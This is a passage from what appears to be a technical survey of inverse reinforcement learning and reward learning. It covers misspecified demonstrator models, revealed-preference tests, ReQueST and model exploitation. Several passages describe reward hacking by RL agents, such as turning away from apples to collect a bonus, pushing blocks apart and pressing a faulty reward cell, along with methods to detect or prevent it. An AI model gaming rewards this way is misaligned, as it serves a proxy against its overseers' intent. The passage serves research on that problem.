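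*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to combining the two views. It assumes that the demonstrator isn't quite rational but some reward near the true one explains their behaviour exactly. This is the same kind of misspecification that Skalse and Abate's test allows. Under this assumption, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as that nearby reward does, apart from the usual error from limited data. A wrong β again only rescales the reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to demonstrators who never make mistakes.

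## Can the demonstrations show that the assumed model is wrong?

If an algorithm's assumptions about a demonstrator are badly wrong, the demonstrations may look unlikely under every reward it considers. Researchers can treat this as a warning even when they have no better model.

### When β falls towards zero

Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds of choosing the better of two actions are exp(β × the difference in their values). If the values differ by 1, someone who chooses the better action nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, so β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Someone who chooses it five times in ten has even odds, so β = ln 1 = 0, which corresponds to choosing at random.

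The best-fitting β can be 0 even for a perfectly sensible person if the robot lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose a colleague stands beside the detour in five of ten demonstrations, and the user would rather risk the laptop than spill coffee on the colleague. The user therefore takes the detour only in the other five. A robot with no feature for the colleague finds no pattern in these choices. If each of its candidate rewards makes one route better than the other by 1, the best fit for every candidate is β = 0.

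Doubling a reward and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so these estimates are comparable only if all the candidate rewards have the same size. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only feature weights whose squares add up to 1.

Many IRL methods can't produce this warning because their designers choose β in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes choosing β in advance as the norm for Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward. In the paper's grid experiments, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality seemed to do less harm than overestimating it.

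### Demonstrations with a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues work with costs, so lower numbers are better. If a path x has features Φ(x) and the person weighs them by θ, the probability of demonstrating x is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

They estimated the sum over all paths x′ from a sample of 1,500. Their robot's model included three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. They paired each of 19 weightings of these features with each of nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 171 pairs after every demonstration.

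The formula implies that, for any given θ, the best β makes the average cost of the model's paths equal to the cost of the demonstration. At β = 0, all 1,500 sampled paths are equally likely, so if the demonstration costs at least as much as their average, no positive β fits better than zero. If the best β is below some threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant.

To test this, the researchers had 12 people guide a real seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, over a laptop, to just above a table. They told the participants what to prioritise and therefore knew the right answer.

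When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with a high β. Combining all 12 still gave the correct weights, but two people had come too close to the laptop, so β peaked at about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations. When the participants instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not one of the robot's features, β was low for every set of weights.

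The method failed when the researchers repeated the second task with the person starting in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred, with a high β, that the person was avoiding the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took a short path, and their demonstrations again gave a low β.

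### Corrections during a task

The researchers had first applied the idea to people who push a robot while it is moving. The robot has to respond quickly here, so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k is the number of joints, which is 7 in this example. Suppose a push with ‖u‖² = 2 brings the cup closer to the table. If the person pushed almost straight down, ‖u\*‖² might be 1.9, which gives β = 7 / 0.2 = 35. If they pushed mostly sideways, ‖u\*‖² might be 0.25, which gives β = 7 / 3.5 = 2. The second person was probably trying to change something other than the cup's height.

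Twelve people each made a single push to change the cup's angle, its height above the table or its distance from them. The researchers calculated β with different features removed from the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the feature that the person was correcting was on the list (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it wasn't. Pushes aimed at missing features still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as a deliberate correction to the listed features would have learned something false.

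In the user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature. The researchers compared a standard method with one that used β to learn less from pushes it couldn't explain. They measured how much the features of the robot's path differed from those of the path participants were supposed to teach.

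Estimating β significantly reduced this error when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods performed about the same when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well it completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background. The researchers had also calibrated the method on pushes whose purpose they knew, and this calibration would be harder in someone's home.

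### What a high or low β leaves open

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. A more flexible reward function makes it more likely that some wrong reward explains a demonstration well. The only remedy they see is more varied data, because a wrong reward that explains one demonstration is less likely to explain them all.

More demonstrations won't reveal the error if the person makes the same mistake every time. For the user who crosses the laptop nine times in ten because the detour is awkward to demonstrate, a reward that scores the laptop route 1 higher than the detour fits with β = 2.2, just as it would for a user who preferred that route. A high β shows that the behaviour is consistent with some reward, but that reward may be wrong.

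A low β also doesn't show which assumption failed. The researchers acknowledge that it could mean a missing feature or a person who doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. In one of their tests, the robot's model allowed for people wanting the cup close to the table, and measured this by adding up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path. The best path under this formula drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so individual demonstrations looked poor and didn't clearly show which feature mattered, but all 12 together identified the right one.

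Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to locate the problem by giving each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path)), with the sum over the features i

Someone who carefully controls a feature tends to keep it similar across demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person probably wasn't attending to the laptop. To judge how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate robots that optimise each feature and robots that ignore it.

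This still doesn't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop (θᵢ = 0) or cares about it but neglected it (βᵢ = 0), because only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. So the robot tells the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and requests more demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with such requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

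### Could any utility function explain the choices?

A low β may mean only that the robot considered the wrong rewards. Economists have a test that avoids this problem, at least for choices made within a budget. Afriat's theorem gives the exact conditions under which some utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward function, could explain a set of purchases. The only restriction on the utility function is that more of any good must be better.

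Suppose someone shops on two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | 5 | 4 |

On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had money left over, so Monday's basket must be worth more to them. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase means that Tuesday's basket is worth more. No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

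With more purchases, a contradiction may involve a long chain of baskets. Afriat's theorem covers all such chains. Let pₖ be the prices at purchase k and xₖ the basket. Some utility function explains the data if and only if there are numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 such that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ)

Here φₖ is the utility of basket k, and λₖ is roughly how much utility one more unit of money would have bought. In the example, pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. The inequalities require Tuesday's utility to be at least λ₁ below Monday's and Monday's to be at least λ₂ below Tuesday's, which is impossible. A computer can quickly check whether the inequalities have a solution for a large dataset, and any solution gives a utility function that fits the data.

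*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies this test to radars, treating a drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. The aim is to find out whether the radar is optimising anything before trying to work out what it is optimising.

Measurement errors can make a rational agent fail the test, so Krishnamurthy adds a statistical detector. It finds the smallest allowance T for which the following inequalities have a solution, where x̄ is a noisy measurement of x:

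φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ ( pₖ·(x̄ₛ − x̄ₖ) + T )

For the two shopping days, T is 1. The detector simulates the measurement noise many times and records M, the largest value that the noise alone adds to any comparison. If M reaches 1 in only 2% of the simulations, noise is an unlikely explanation. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the shopper wasn't maximising any utility function.

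Krishnamurthy proves that the detector wrongly rejects a rational agent with probability at most γ, which the analyst chooses. This guarantee requires knowing how the noise is distributed. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) proves a version of it for an agent that sees the prices with noise, but its analysis could not handle noise in the prices and the responses together. There is no such limit on the probability of accepting an agent that isn't rational. The analyst can reduce that probability by searching for more revealing prices, but the search may stop at a local optimum.

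People make occasional mistakes, and a single mistake can make a large dataset fail the test, so economists also measure how close the choices come to passing. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the purchases that are consistent with one another. It is 0.5 for the two shopping days, because either day is consistent alone. The Afriat index is based on how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here it is 0.8, because a budget of 4 instead of 5 leaves nothing over after buying the other basket.

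Passing the test is weak evidence that the inferred utility is what the person wants, because someone with a consistent bias can pass too. If the budgets never force a choice between two baskets, everyone passes. To use the test on the robot arm, researchers would have to vary the cost of each route and let people trade one thing against another, instead of collecting ordinary demonstrations. Failing is also ambiguous, since the shopper may have bought more apples on Tuesday because a guest was coming.

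### How much information would have to be missing?

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the possibility that the person knew something that nobody recorded. They imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. If the treatments differ in value by 1, the Boltzmann model would fit β = ln 3, or about 1.1, even though the doctors never made a mistake.

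Their method assumes that the demonstrators are nearly optimal and estimates how much extra information this would require. It first learns an ordinary reward r(x, a) from the recorded observations x and actions a. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustments:

rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ, with the sum over the locations k

The function κ is close to 1 when x is near the location μₖ and falls towards zero further away. Each z therefore makes one action more or less attractive in one region. The algorithm searches for small adjustments that make the recorded actions look optimal, and the average total size of z per trajectory measures how much might be missing. Freezing r prevents the algorithm from fitting the remaining behaviour by changing the shared reward.

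In the navigation tasks, an agent moved around a square and turned left or right at certain places, depending on yes-or-no facts that the observer couldn't see. One fact controlled a single turn in the first task and two turns in the second. In the third, two independent facts controlled one turn each. In the cancer simulator, a doctor decided each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy, and the researchers hid different parts of the patient's state. Accuracy is the percentage of actions that the model matched. For the navigation tasks, it includes only the places where the agent had to turn.

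| Task | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two other features hidden | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only the month visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |

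z was larger when more facts were hidden. Ordinary IRL was about equally inaccurate in the two navigation tasks with two turns, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them, but the size of z did. The adjustments also showed where information was missing. When only the month was visible in the cancer simulator, the largest adjustments were near months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL did worst.

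Benac and colleagues also studied 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. With all the recorded features, ordinary IRL matched 63.2% of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4%, with a z of 5.63. With time as the only feature, z was 13.66. Adding features that hardly predicted treatment left z almost unchanged, at 13.56, so z doesn't depend only on how many features are missing.

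The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. The model had 120 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of 30 locations and four actions, and they were fitted to each patient's own treatment, which had about 60 recorded decisions on average. A penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but such a flexible model could also fit ordinary mistakes. The changes in z as the researchers hid information are more convincing. However, the value of 5.63 has no natural unit, and the researchers compare sizes only when a setting that controls the model's randomness stays fixed.

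The method also can't show that the clinicians were right. If they sometimes chose badly, it would attribute their errors to missing information. The researchers say that someone who trusts the records more than the clinicians might prefer to assume that the clinicians made mistakes.

### Checking predictions

A more familiar test is whether a learned reward predicts behaviour the algorithm hasn't seen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) used learned rewards to solve 1,000 new grid problems and compared the results with the teacher's. Poor results show that something is wrong, but good results can be misleading if the new problems resemble the old ones. This happened in the simulated reaching task that Tien and colleagues studied.

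Posterior predictive checks can reveal errors that a simple accuracy score misses. An analyst samples rewards and values of β according to the probabilities the algorithm assigned them, simulates a set of demonstrations from each sample, and compares these with the real ones. Suppose a user takes the laptop route five times and then the detour five times, perhaps because someone moved a chair. A model with β = 0 correctly predicts how often the user takes each route. But it also predicts an average of 4.5 switches between routes over the ten demonstrations, and the user switched only once. The chance of one switch or none under this model is 10 in 512, or about 2%, so the model is probably missing something that changed halfway through.

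These checks seem to be rare in IRL, but researchers use them in neighbouring fields. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets from a model of people's decisions about whether to work. It compared these datasets with the real data on how often people worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. The model passed the check on a measure if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the real average.

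A check of only the frequencies would miss the user's change of route. Because the result depends on what is measured, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that passing a check is not enough to validate a model. It adds that a failure could come from the model or from a poor approximation in the inference, such as too small a sample of paths.

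Checking a model against the data used to fit it also makes problems harder to detect, because the fit has already adapted to those data. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, list testing on held-out data as one remedy and propose another. They fit the model once in the usual way and once with a mixture of parameter values. If a single value is correct, both fits should settle on it as data accumulate. If the mixture stays spread out, no single value explains the data well. They tried this on simulated data and on a problem in seismology, where it revealed that the assumed sensor locations were wrong. For the robot arm, if the mixture still included both rewards that favour the laptop route and rewards that favour the detour after many demonstrations, that would suggest the user's choice depends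 on something the robot can't see.

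## What does planning in a learned model of the environment reveal?

Demonstrations can reveal an error only in situations that somebody has demonstrated. A learned reward can fit every demonstration and still assign 10 to holding the cup over the sink, because no user ever took the cup there. Researchers can find such an error before the robot acts on it by searching a learned dynamics model for behaviour that the learned reward scores highly and showing the result to a person. For example, a user can watch a predicted video of the arm holding the cup over the sink and object.

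### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It starts with recordings of the environment that nobody has rated, for example of an agent acting at random. The algorithm fits a generative model to them, which gives a probability to any path τ of states and actions:

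p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and the other factors are the learned dynamics model.

The reward model is a group of neural networks that classify each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each class has a fixed reward, and a step's reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In one task the three rewards were 1, 0 and −10, so a step with a 30% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe gets a reward of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.

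The algorithm then constructs four paths to show the user, each of which maximises a different quantity J:

| What J measures | Why the user's label is useful |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The label is likely to change the learned reward |
| Predicted reward | The path may actually be bad, which exposes reward hacking |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Unsafe steps are rare in ordinary data |
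| Novelty | The path is unlike any that the user has labelled |

Uncertainty here means disagreement between the networks, measured by the average KL divergence of each network's prediction from the group's average. If every network gives a step a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being unsafe, the measure is zero. If half the networks give it a 100% chance of being good and the other half a 100% chance of being unsafe, the measure is log 2, or about 0.69.

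A search for the largest J alone might produce nonsense, such as an arm that jumps across the room. The algorithm therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where λ sets the penalty for unrealistic paths. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. A large λ keeps the paths close to the recordings, which could rule out the sink again. The researchers write λ = ∞ for a stricter version, in which the algorithm chooses only the actions and the dynamics model supplies every following state.

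The user labels each step of the four paths, the networks train on all the labels so far, and the search repeats with the updated reward. The user can stop when the highest-scoring paths look good, the lowest-scoring ones look bad, and the uncertain ones are hard for a person to judge too. An agent starts acting only after the user stops, using the dynamics model and the learned reward to plan.

### A trap and a racing car

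Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled each step according to the true reward. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in a square that also contained a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. In two comparison methods, the simulated users labelled only paths that an agent had taken in the training environment, by following the current learned reward or moving at random.

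The comparison methods learned nothing about the trap because the paths they learned from rarely went near it. Their agents never succeeded in the test environment and got caught in the trap 75% of the time. The reward learned with ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent using it never entered the trap.

The search also exposed a case of reward hacking. The first demonstrations contained neutral states in the lower left and good ones at the goal, which was further up and to the right. The networks extrapolated this trend and predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal, so the first paths with the highest predicted reward ended in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled these as neutral, the highest-scoring paths ended inside the goal.

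This test provides little evidence about learned dynamics, because the researchers wrote the navigation dynamics by hand. With λ = 0, each question was also a single step from the start to any point in the square, so the search could place the agent in the trap without finding a route there. The researchers had designed the task as a sanity check that λ = 0 should pass and λ = ∞ should fail. When they tested the agents from the original starting corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real paths, and sometimes did worse.

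Car Racing, a video game seen from above, was a better test. ReQueST learned the dynamics from images and asked a simulated user to label 50-step drives. The user labelled driving onto a new patch of road as good and leaving the road as unsafe. ReQueST earned a higher true reward than the comparison methods, even though training and testing had the same starting conditions. It also beat a method that showed the user random drives from the same dynamics model, so searching for drives to show the user helped. Leaving out the drives with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance the most, because few ordinary drives left the road.

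In this game, λ = ∞ worked best. Even a high finite λ gave incomprehensible images until the researchers started every imagined drive from a real frame and restricted how the search could alter what came next. All these results are averages of only three runs.

### Human raters in a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw a simulated arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

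Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around the arenas, with instructions to explore thoroughly and stay safe. The researchers trained a dynamics model on these recordings to predict future images. Contractors then spent another 10 hours rating clips that the model generated, drawing a curve for each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For the next 200, the algorithm searched for actions that gave the highest or lowest predicted reward.

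The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one, and a standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors recording the exploration data. Repeating the rest of the process without the recordings that contained falls made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

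In another version, the distance between two red blocks set the reward that the arena sent to the agent. The standard agent kept its reward high by pushing the blocks apart and hardly performed the task. Only the ReQueST agents, which got their reward from the contractors' curves, learned to collect apples.

The researchers had hoped to check the finished agent by running it in the learned dynamics model, but the predicted images didn't match the arena closely enough or stay coherent for a whole episode. The reward model's error on held-out ratings also didn't predict the agent's performance well. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by watching agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world application.

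One error came from a rule the researchers wrote themselves. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when the agent ate an apple. Some agents collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

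### Finding out which part is wrong

When an agent with a learned reward model and a learned dynamics model does badly, either model could be responsible. To find out which, Rahtz and colleagues started the dynamics model from the real situation in which an agent had failed, steered through it with a keyboard, and watched the predicted reward. The reward model was wrong if an apple stayed sharp but the predicted reward didn't rise as they approached it, and the dynamics model was wrong if the picture became a jumble of colours. They also looked at plans the agent had considered and rejected. One agent had considered going to a visible apple but turned away because the reward model hadn't responded to it.

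A more systematic way is to score the same plan three times. Let G(reward, dynamics) be the plan's return, with hats for the learned versions. Then

G(R̂, P̂) − G(R, P) = [ G(R̂, P̂) − G(R̂, P) ] + [ G(R̂, P) − G(R, P) ]

The left side is how far the prediction exceeds what the user really gets. The first bracket changes only the dynamics, and the second changes only the reward. Here are two examples in which the same prediction fails for different reasons:

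| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, learned dynamics | 10 | 10 |
| Learned reward, real environment | 9.5 | 2 |
| True reward, real environment | 1 | 1.8 |
| Gap due to the dynamics model | 0.5 | 8 |
| Gap due to the learned reward | 8.5 | 0.2 |

Plan A might move the cup over the sink. The arm does almost exactly what the dynamics model predicted, and the learned reward wrongly gives the result a high score. In plan B, the dynamics model might predict that the coffee stays in the cup during a fast turn. When the coffee spills, the learned reward correctly gives a low score, so asking more about the user's preferences wouldn't help.

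The total gap alone can be misleading because its two parts can cancel. Scores of 10, 4 and 9 give a gap of only 1, but the dynamics model makes the plan look better by 6 and the learned reward makes it look worse by 5. The scores also have to be in the same units. A learned reward that is exactly twice the true one would give 10, 10 and 5, which makes the learned reward look wrong even though it ranks every plan correctly. One fix is to first rescale the learned reward to match the true one on two ordinary plans that start in the same place and finish the task.

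The main drawback is that somebody has to carry out the plan to get the second and third scores. This may be acceptable with an empty cup, but it gives up the advantage of finding errors before the robot acts. The alternative is to use the true reward in the learned dynamics as the middle score:

G(R̂, P̂) − G(R, P) = [ G(R̂, P̂) − G(R, P̂) ] + [ G(R, P̂) − G(R, P) ]

A person can supply G(R, P̂) by rating the imagined clip, so the first bracket now measures the error in the reward without any real action. A ReQueST question in effect does this. But this approach assumes the person can rate whatever the dynamics model produces, including events that could never happen.

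### Rewards for states that don't exist

The true reward may have no clear value in an impossible state. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, shows this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of -1, and a hit gives 20 in the middle of a target or 10 elsewhere. The game shows a different explosion for each kind of hit.

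Suppose the dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include both the bullet and the part of the target it is about to hit, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never occurs in the real game. A reward function could give this image any value and still be correct on every real image. For planning, the best value would be 20, because the bullet has hit the middle of the target, but the reward function could not learn this from any amount of data from the real game.

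Talvitie first derives a bound of the usual kind, with a proof that adds and subtracts the learned reward in the real environment, as in the three scores above. Let M be the largest possible reward. When planning T steps ahead, the error in the predicted return is at most

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E| R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(sₜ, aₜ) | + 2M Σ γᵗ E[ probability of a wrong next state ]

with the first sum over t = 1 to T and the second over t = 1 to T − 1. This bound is too pessimistic, since it counts every wrong state as if the reward there were as wrong as possible. Talvitie's new bound compares the real and imagined rewards directly:

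error in predicted return ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E| R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ) |

Here sₜ is the real state and zₜ the imagined state after the same actions. Talvitie calls the right-hand side the hallucinated reward error. Even if the learned reward is perfect on real images, a step where it gives the malformed explosion 0 contributes an error of 20 before discounting. The step contributes no error if the learned reward gives 20, although the image is still wrong. The new bound is never larger than the earlier one, but both require an environment without randomness and actions chosen without looking at the state.

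The bound suggests training the reward function on images generated by the dynamics model. The learner takes the same actions in the real game and in the model, then pairs each generated image with the reward from the real game. Talvitie compared the resulting reward function with one trained on real images and with a "perfect" one written by hand from the rules of the game. When the patches were too small, planning with the perfect reward function failed, even after the dynamics model had been trained to stay stable over long predictions. The agent also did poorly with the reward function trained on real images. With the one trained on generated images, and the same kind of stable dynamics model, it did about as well as an agent that planned with perfect dynamics.

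This complicates showing imagined clips to people. Talvitie's method needs the real reward at every step, which isn't available when the learner is still trying to find out what the reward is. A person can rate only what is on the screen. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to rate very blurry scenes as 0 and to treat a partly visible apple as if it weren't there. These rules made the ratings more consistent, but an agent trained on those ratings has little reason to approach a real apple that its dynamics model predicts badly. The researchers suspect that most of their reward model's mistakes came from poor predicted images.

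The opposite error can also occur. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes existing reward measures giving high scores to generated videos of robots failing their tasks.

### Planners that exploit the dynamics

A planner can choose the wrong route even with a correct reward function if its learned dynamics are wrong. In the earlier example, a spill has a penalty of 40 and a probability of 0.1. The expected return is 5 for the laptop route and 8 for the detour. If the learned dynamics put the probability of a spill at 0.01, the expected penalty is 0.4 instead of 4. The laptop route then has a predicted return of 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, so the robot takes it.

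Researchers call this model exploitation. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. Its world model (another name for a learned dynamics model) sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after the gripper had missed it. A better search couldn't fix this, so the researchers ran the planner, recorded its failures and retrained both the world model and the planner. On the harder version of the task, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one kind of world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

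*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the real dynamics and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the learned dynamics, with the same reward in both cases. The two dynamics are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the cup example, π takes the detour and π′ crosses the laptop.

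The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes a policy and all small enough variations of it. In such a set, the real and learned dynamics are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is based on how the two returns change as the policy changes slightly. If some change raises one return and lowers the other, the policies before and after it form an exploiting pair. If no change does this, the two returns always rise and fall together, so the rankings are the same.

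The theorem also applies when we consider only policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic. But it shows only that a misranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and a planner may never come across them.

The paper therefore also defines a version that ignores small disagreements. The dynamics are ε-exploitable if both inequalities hold by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the real and learned probabilities of any set of next states, over all states and actions. Exploitation by more than ε is then impossible if

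1 / (1 − γ) ≤ ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The left side is the effective horizon, measured in steps. The right side is the "safe horizon".

If ε is 1, which is the largest possible reward in a single step, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10, so its dynamics model can be wrong by up to 1/81, or about 1.2%. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 and the limit falls to about 0.01%. Planning ten times further ahead therefore requires a model about 120 times more accurate.

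No better formula is possible in the worst case, but exploitation can be much smaller in typical cases. In two small examples with γ = 0.9 and a largest possible return of 10, the formula gave upper limits on exploitation of 8.79 and 8.52, while the actual limits were 0.66 and 4.35. All the paper's results assume finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes most robots.

Some planners seem to avoid the problem in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns across three training runs on one task, in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. According to *CriticJEPA* (2026), changing how an agent generates and judges its plans can also improve control without changing the learned dynamics.

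Model exploitation can look like an error in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever wrong dynamics reverse the order of two policies, some wrong reward would also reverse it under the real dynamics. Someone who knows only that the agent chose the worse policy therefore can't tell whether to fix the dynamics model or the reward. The middle score in the three-way comparison can be used to tell which one is at fault.

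### Asking whether it could happen

Asking people a badly chosen question can make model exploitation worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by passing through a wall. If asked which route is better at the task, a person may choose the shorter one, and an algorithm that learns from this answer will reward walking through walls. If asked which route is more realistic, the same person will probably choose the longer one.

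Their method uses such answers to correct the dynamics. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the total reward of a clip with the log probability of its steps under the dynamics model:

P(A more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))), where ℓ = Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

Comparisons carry little information about dynamics. Training a dynamics model from scratch took around a million comparisons, all answered correctly by a program, to match training on 1,000 recorded steps. Repairing an existing model took far fewer, especially when the comparisons focused on places where several copies of the model disagreed. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons focused on those places raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons started from random places.

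### When a rough model is enough

An agent may not need an accurate model of the dynamics if it only has to decide which of two policies is better. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use such comparisons to stop an agent from learning to exploit a faulty reward. The agent first learns a reward model from experience that contains no reward hacking. When it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It simulates both copies and scores them with its current reward model and current estimate of future reward. The agent keeps the new experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

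If these scores are always within ε of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Across seven tasks, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a learned dynamics model on one of these tasks, Box Moving. The agent moves up or down in a small grid, and stepping on an arrow pushes a box in the arrow's direction. The aim is to move the box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives an extra reward of 5. An ordinary agent keeps pressing this cell even though doing so moves the box down. They trained a small neural network on 50 episodes of random movement and used it to simulate the two copies. Their agent still avoided the faulty cell and matched the agent trained on the true reward.

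This is compatible with the theorem on exploitation, which implies only that the learned dynamics must misrank at least one pair of policies. The two copies behaved very differently, and the same errors in the dynamics affected both scores. The copies had also learned from recorded experience, so, unlike a planner, neither had searched the dynamics model for errors to exploit.

But the test was very narrow, because only Box Moving used learned dynamics. In the other six tasks, the researchers simulated the copies with the true dynamics. One of those tasks includes a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and the method worked there only because the researchers supplied dynamics that ignored the illusion. Box Moving was also one of five tasks in which an agent did equally well without comparing policies, by freezing its reward model after the initial training and accepting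 all new experience.

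## What does changing the assumed horizon or the environment reveal?

An algorithm that learns a reward from demonstrations has to assume how far ahead the demonstrator plans (the horizon) and how the environment responds to each action. Researchers can change the assumed horizon or the environment and check whether the learned reward still leads to sensible behaviour. The change sometimes improves the result.

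### Learning with a shorter horizon

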